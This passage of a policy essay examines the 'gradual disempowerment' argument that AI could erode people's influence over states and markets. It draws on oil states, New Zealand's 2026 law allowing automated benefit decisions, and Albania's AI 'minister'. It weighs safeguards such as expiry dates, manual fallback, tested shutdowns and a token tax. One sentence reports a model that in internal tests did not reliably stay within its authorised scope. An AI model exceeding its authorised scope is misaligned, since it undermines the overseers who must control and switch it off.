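Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any AI system seizing power. People influence institutions deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because institutions can't function without them. For states and markets, the argument has five premises:

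1. States and markets serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers.
2. AI will become able to do most of this work better or more cheaply than people.
3. Competition will push governments and companies to use it, because those that keep people in charge will fall behind.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them, and people will have less power to insist.
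5. Voting, law and culture won't make up for this, because the same changes weaken them too.

If all five are true, people could permanently lose influence over the institutions that govern them, while elections still take place and oversight boards still meet.

Suppose a government wants to break up a peaceful protest. Today it needs police officers who are willing to do it, and some may refuse or have relatives in the crowd. A government with automated surveillance and security forces would need far fewer people to agree. It might also predict the protest and prevent it.

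In the milder version of this future, people live well. Crime falls and public services improve. Ministers still sign the laws, but they rely on AI systems to draft new ones and explain existing ones. Citizens would resemble the slave with a kindly master in Pettit's account of domination. In the harsher version, people can't even secure food and land, because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

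### The comparison with oil states

Nobody has seen a state that doesn't need its people, so Kulveit and colleagues look at the nearest existing case, the rentier state, whose government lives mainly on outside income, such as oil revenue, instead of taxing its citizens. Citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way.

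*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) makes the same comparison but says that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. But those citizens can't vote their rulers out, so the two countries better illustrate the milder future, in which people are comfortable but have little influence.

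Norway is a counterexample. It has had a constitution since 1814, its governments have depended on parliament's support since 1884, and women gained the vote on equal terms in 1913, long before oil companies found the first large field in 1969. It then became one of the world's richest oil producers and remained one of its most democratic countries. It saves its oil revenue in a public fund, and since 2001 a fiscal guideline has limited how much of the fund the government should spend each year.

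Research on many countries is also divided. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Perhaps oil mainly helps existing rulers stay in power, which would explain why it harmed democracy so little in Norway. Most of the countries adopting AI fastest, apart from China, already have elected governments and working courts, so they are more like Norway than Saudi Arabia.

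But oil replaces only tax revenue. Norwegians still pay high taxes, and they still teach in the schools, serve in the army and run the ministries. Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can survive a large independent income if its institutions were in place before the money arrived, but it isn't evidence about whether a democracy would survive if the state also stopped needing its citizens' work.

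### Votes, law and property without economic need

Pensioners are a problem for the argument that people lose political power once their labour is no longer needed. Most have stopped working, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. Voting might protect everyone else in the same way.

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves. A state that still needs those workers has to consider what they want for their parents. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that votes have no effect. A minister who loses an election loses her job regardless of who pays the taxes. The argument works only if AI weakens elections themselves, for instance by controlling what voters learn or by making laws too complicated for them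 to follow.

People could also keep their influence by owning assets, such as shares in AI companies, which would give them profits to live on and votes at shareholders' meetings. Kulveit and colleagues cite the counterexample of England's landed aristocrats, who began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats' decline was slow, and many of their families stayed rich. Many people also own no shares, so ownership would protect them only if somebody redistributed shares first.

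A government could instead tax AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would give people money but make them more dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Everyone would then be in the same position as the wallet's recipients, who can't risk annoying the agency that pays them.

Perhaps the most practical objection to predictions of permanent loss is that people have taken control back before. Courts and campaigners ended both SyRI and Robodebt, although officials wanted to keep them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that handing decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, who may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain how each of these would fail.

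SyRI and Robodebt were arguably easy to give up because neither was essential to running the country, and the agencies still had staff who could investigate fraud in other ways. Robodebt also harmed hundreds of thousands of people who could complain about it. A system that paid nearly everyone correctly and saved billions would be much harder to remove, even if people outside the agency could no longer check or change its rules.

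### Evidence and forecasts

There is evidence that states serve their people partly because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues draw on historical research that links the spread of schooling and political rights to governments' need for taxes, soldiers and skilled workers. The examples of Norway and the pensioners suggest that need is only one of the reasons, and nobody knows how much the other reasons would achieve without it.

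The evidence that AI can replace people is more limited. Labour's share of American national income has stayed around 60% for over a century despite extensive automation. An August 2026 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap may be the beginning of what Kulveit and colleagues predict, or it may be limited to some entry-level jobs.

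Competition and savings clearly encourage organisations to adopt AI. The claim that this pressure will become impossible to resist is a forecast, and governments have often banned profitable practices, including child labour. No state seems to have stopped responding to its people because AI made them unnecessary, so that premise is also a forecast, as is the claim that the loss of control would be permanent. The argument describes a serious possibility but gives little basis for judging how likely it is.

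### New Zealand lets software make "any decision"

Governments are already handing over decisions on a smaller scale, with elected parliaments' approval. New Zealand's parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill on 29 May 2026. Crimp reports in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions* that it did so under urgency, a procedure that skipped the select committee stage and its public consultation. The bill became law on 4 June, according to New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), and most of it took effect on 1 July.

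The earlier law allowed New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development to automate only decisions on listed subjects. The *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, as introduced, repeals that list and lets the ministry approve an automated system to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under the welfare legislation it administers. The ministry must follow a standard that covers accuracy, bias, transparency and human oversight, among other topics. It must consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission about the standard, but it approves it itself.

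The government describes the law much more narrowly. In New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), minister Louise Upston says software will make only straightforward decisions that need no discretion, leaving case managers more time for clients. Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* likewise describes rules-based decisions, and 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports that the ministry has said it won't use generative AI for them. These plans are reassuring, but a later minister could change them without asking parliament because the bill's wording is so broad.

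The Ministry of Social Development's plans for automated decisions have already changed once. RNZ (2025) reported the ministry as saying that it didn't use them for sanctions or failures to meet obligations, and didn't plan to. Since 1 July 2026, the ministry's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) has allowed software to suspend payments to people who care for orphans and other children whose parents can't support them, if the carers don't respond to a review in time. Such a suspension may not count as a sanction in law, but the carer still loses the money.

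The officials who prepared the bill recorded its weaknesses in the Ministry of Social Development's *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2026). The Privacy Commissioner's office welcomed the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about such a general power. The ministry had not consulted Māori specifically, although they are overrepresented among benefit recipients. The statement also says that the bill neither creates nor amends any decision-making power that could significantly affect people's rights, but it acknowledges elsewhere that people's payments could fall or stop. The ministry could argue that it already had those powers and would only use them differently, but the main thing parliament had to consider was the transfer of a power from an official to a computer.

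The Green Party (2026) compared the bill to Robodebt, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law* objects that parliament passed it after seeing only a redacted impact statement. The comparison with Robodebt is premature, since nobody has shown that the new system applies an unlawful rule. It is fairer as a warning about passing such a law without hearings, which might have revealed an unlawful rule.

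New Zealand is a democracy that has delegated control but can still take it back, so for now this is not the permanent loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear. The election of 7 November 2026 left the governing parties with 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority, according to Hindustan Times' *New Zealand Election Ends in Deadlock, Turns Outsider Into Kingmaker*. Whoever forms the next government could ask parliament to narrow or repeal the Act.

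In 2026, Australia's government proposed something similar in a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. The bill would let computers make more kinds of decisions. After the trouble with the aged-care tool, members of parliament have good reason to ask whether officials could replace a wrong result with their own decision, and whether the software would make that possible.

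### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become minister for public procurement. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant on the government's website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions about public tenders and free them from corruption.

Diella was called a minister but held no office of its own. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be people who could sit in parliament, and the president's decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Rama therefore had to answer for whatever it did. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional and protested when a video speech by Diella was played in parliament.

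In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors had the head of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest in an investigation into rigged tenders. The investigation doesn't establish guilt, and it concerned people's conduct rather than Diella's decisions. But it illustrates why software can't remove corruption by itself. People still write the tender requirements, choose the data and maintain the system, and they can be bribed instead of the official who used to pick the winner. It is unclear how many tenders, if any, Diella has decided.

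Calling software a minister also gives Rama an excuse if a bad contract goes through, because he can say that the machine chose it.

### Expiry dates

A parliament can make delegation easier to reverse by giving it an end date. Supporters of the automation then need evidence that it works and have to win a vote to continue it, whereas without an end date opponents have to win a vote to stop it. The New Zealand bill puts a three-year expiry date only on a minor power to make transitional regulations, and not on the power to automate any decision.

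Legislators may renew a power without much thought. The US Congress put expiry dates on parts of the Patriot Act, a 2001 surveillance law, and extended them repeatedly before letting three provisions lapse in 2020. An expiry date is more useful if the law also requires an independent report beforehand, with figures on wrong decisions and successful appeals. It helps less if the agency has dismissed everyone who could do the work by hand, because legislators would have to choose between renewing the power and stopping payments.

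### Trained staff and a manual fallback

Suppose the agency behind the benefits wallet reviews each of its million recipients once a year, and a review by hand takes half an hour. Doing every review by hand would take 500,000 hours a year, or about 333 officials working 1,500 hours each. If the agency has kept only 50 officials who know how to do it, they can review 150,000 people a year. Parliament could order the software switched off, but those officials would need almost seven years to review everyone once.

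Keeping 333 officials in reserve would cancel much of the saving. A cheaper fallback is to keep paying everyone the last amount known to be correct and use the 50 officials for new claims and urgent changes. If 1% of recipients become ineligible each month, and each receives $650, the agency overpays $6.5 million in the first month and $13 million in the second. This is expensive, but it gives the agency a few weeks to repair the system without leaving anyone unable to pay their rent.

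New Zealand has had a warning about having too few staff. In August 2026 it emerged that some people's benefits had been wrongly suspended, after ministers had told parliament that none had. The Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits* reports that the ministry couldn't say how many. The cause was a backlog of paperwork under a 2025 law on benefit reviews, not the new Act. The Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) blames job cuts and predicts that the ministry won't be able to monitor its automated decisions properly. The association is a trade union with an interest in opposing job cuts, but its prediction is reasonable. Under the ministry's own standard, staff must take a substantial part in a decision if the ministry can't remove bias from the software, so it needs to keep enough staff to do this.

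Staff also need practice working out benefits themselves, because they lose the skill if they only watch a screen. The Public Service Association's *Stop using AI as an excuse to sack public servants, PSA warns* (2026) quotes the Maxim Institute, a think tank, which fears a government run by systems that "humans supervise rather than truly control". An agency could reduce this risk by having each official decide a few cases a week without the software.

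### Tested shutdown and several providers

An agency doesn't know that it can switch a system off until it has tried. It could turn off the wallet's risk model in one district for a week each year and check whether payments still arrive and how long the restart takes. It might find that another program had been using the risk scores to set the order of appeals. Someone outside the technical team should order the test shutdown, since an agency can lose days arguing about who has the authority.

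Stopping a system is harder if it doesn't keep to its instructions. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report. A benefits agency can limit this danger by giving software only the access its task needs. For instance, a program that writes prompts about saving shouldn't be able to stop a payment.

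Using several suppliers helps when a contract makes it hard to take back control. If one company owns the code and holds the records, it can charge almost anything to continue, and the agency may have to accept. The agency has a much stronger position if it owns its rules and data in a form another supplier can use. A second supplier provides little protection, though, if both build on the same AI model. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that institutions sharing models or infrastructure may fail together. Two suppliers also cost more than one, so having a second makes most sense for functions that can't stop, such as the monthly payment.

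### A tax on AI use

Expiry dates and trained staff protect a single agency, but Kulveit and colleagues are worried about the whole economy. Irwin and colleagues want to study a tax on AI use, partly to protect government revenue. They use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of national income:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

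α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If α is 0.4 and ε is 0.5, the maximum is 0.6 / 1.3, or about 46%. If AI pushes α to 0.9, the maximum drops to 0.1 / 1.05, or just under 10%.

The proposed tax would apply to tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and that companies already use for billing. At a rate of 10%, a provider would owe 10 cents for every $1 it charges for tokens. The company that runs the computers would check the provider's token count from outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system from within. Each country would collect the tax on AI used there, so countries without AI companies would also benefit.

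Irwin and colleagues rate the tax as easy to audit and unlikely to harm innovation, but these are their own judgements, not trial results. They acknowledge that powerful AI-producing countries might block it, and that models organisations run on their own machines are an unsolved problem. They would tax only final consumers and exempt AI services sold between businesses. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI might therefore pay nothing, so the tax would do little to slow the replacement of workers.

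It could even make control harder to take back. A government that earns $20 billion a year from AI use loses $10 billion if it halves that use, which gives it a reason to leave harmful systems running. Oil states face the same problem, and Norway's answer may work here too. Parliament could put the revenue into a fund, or pay it to citizens by a formula fixed in law, so that the yearly budget doesn't come to rely on it. A minister could then switch off a harmful system without first having to find new money for schools.
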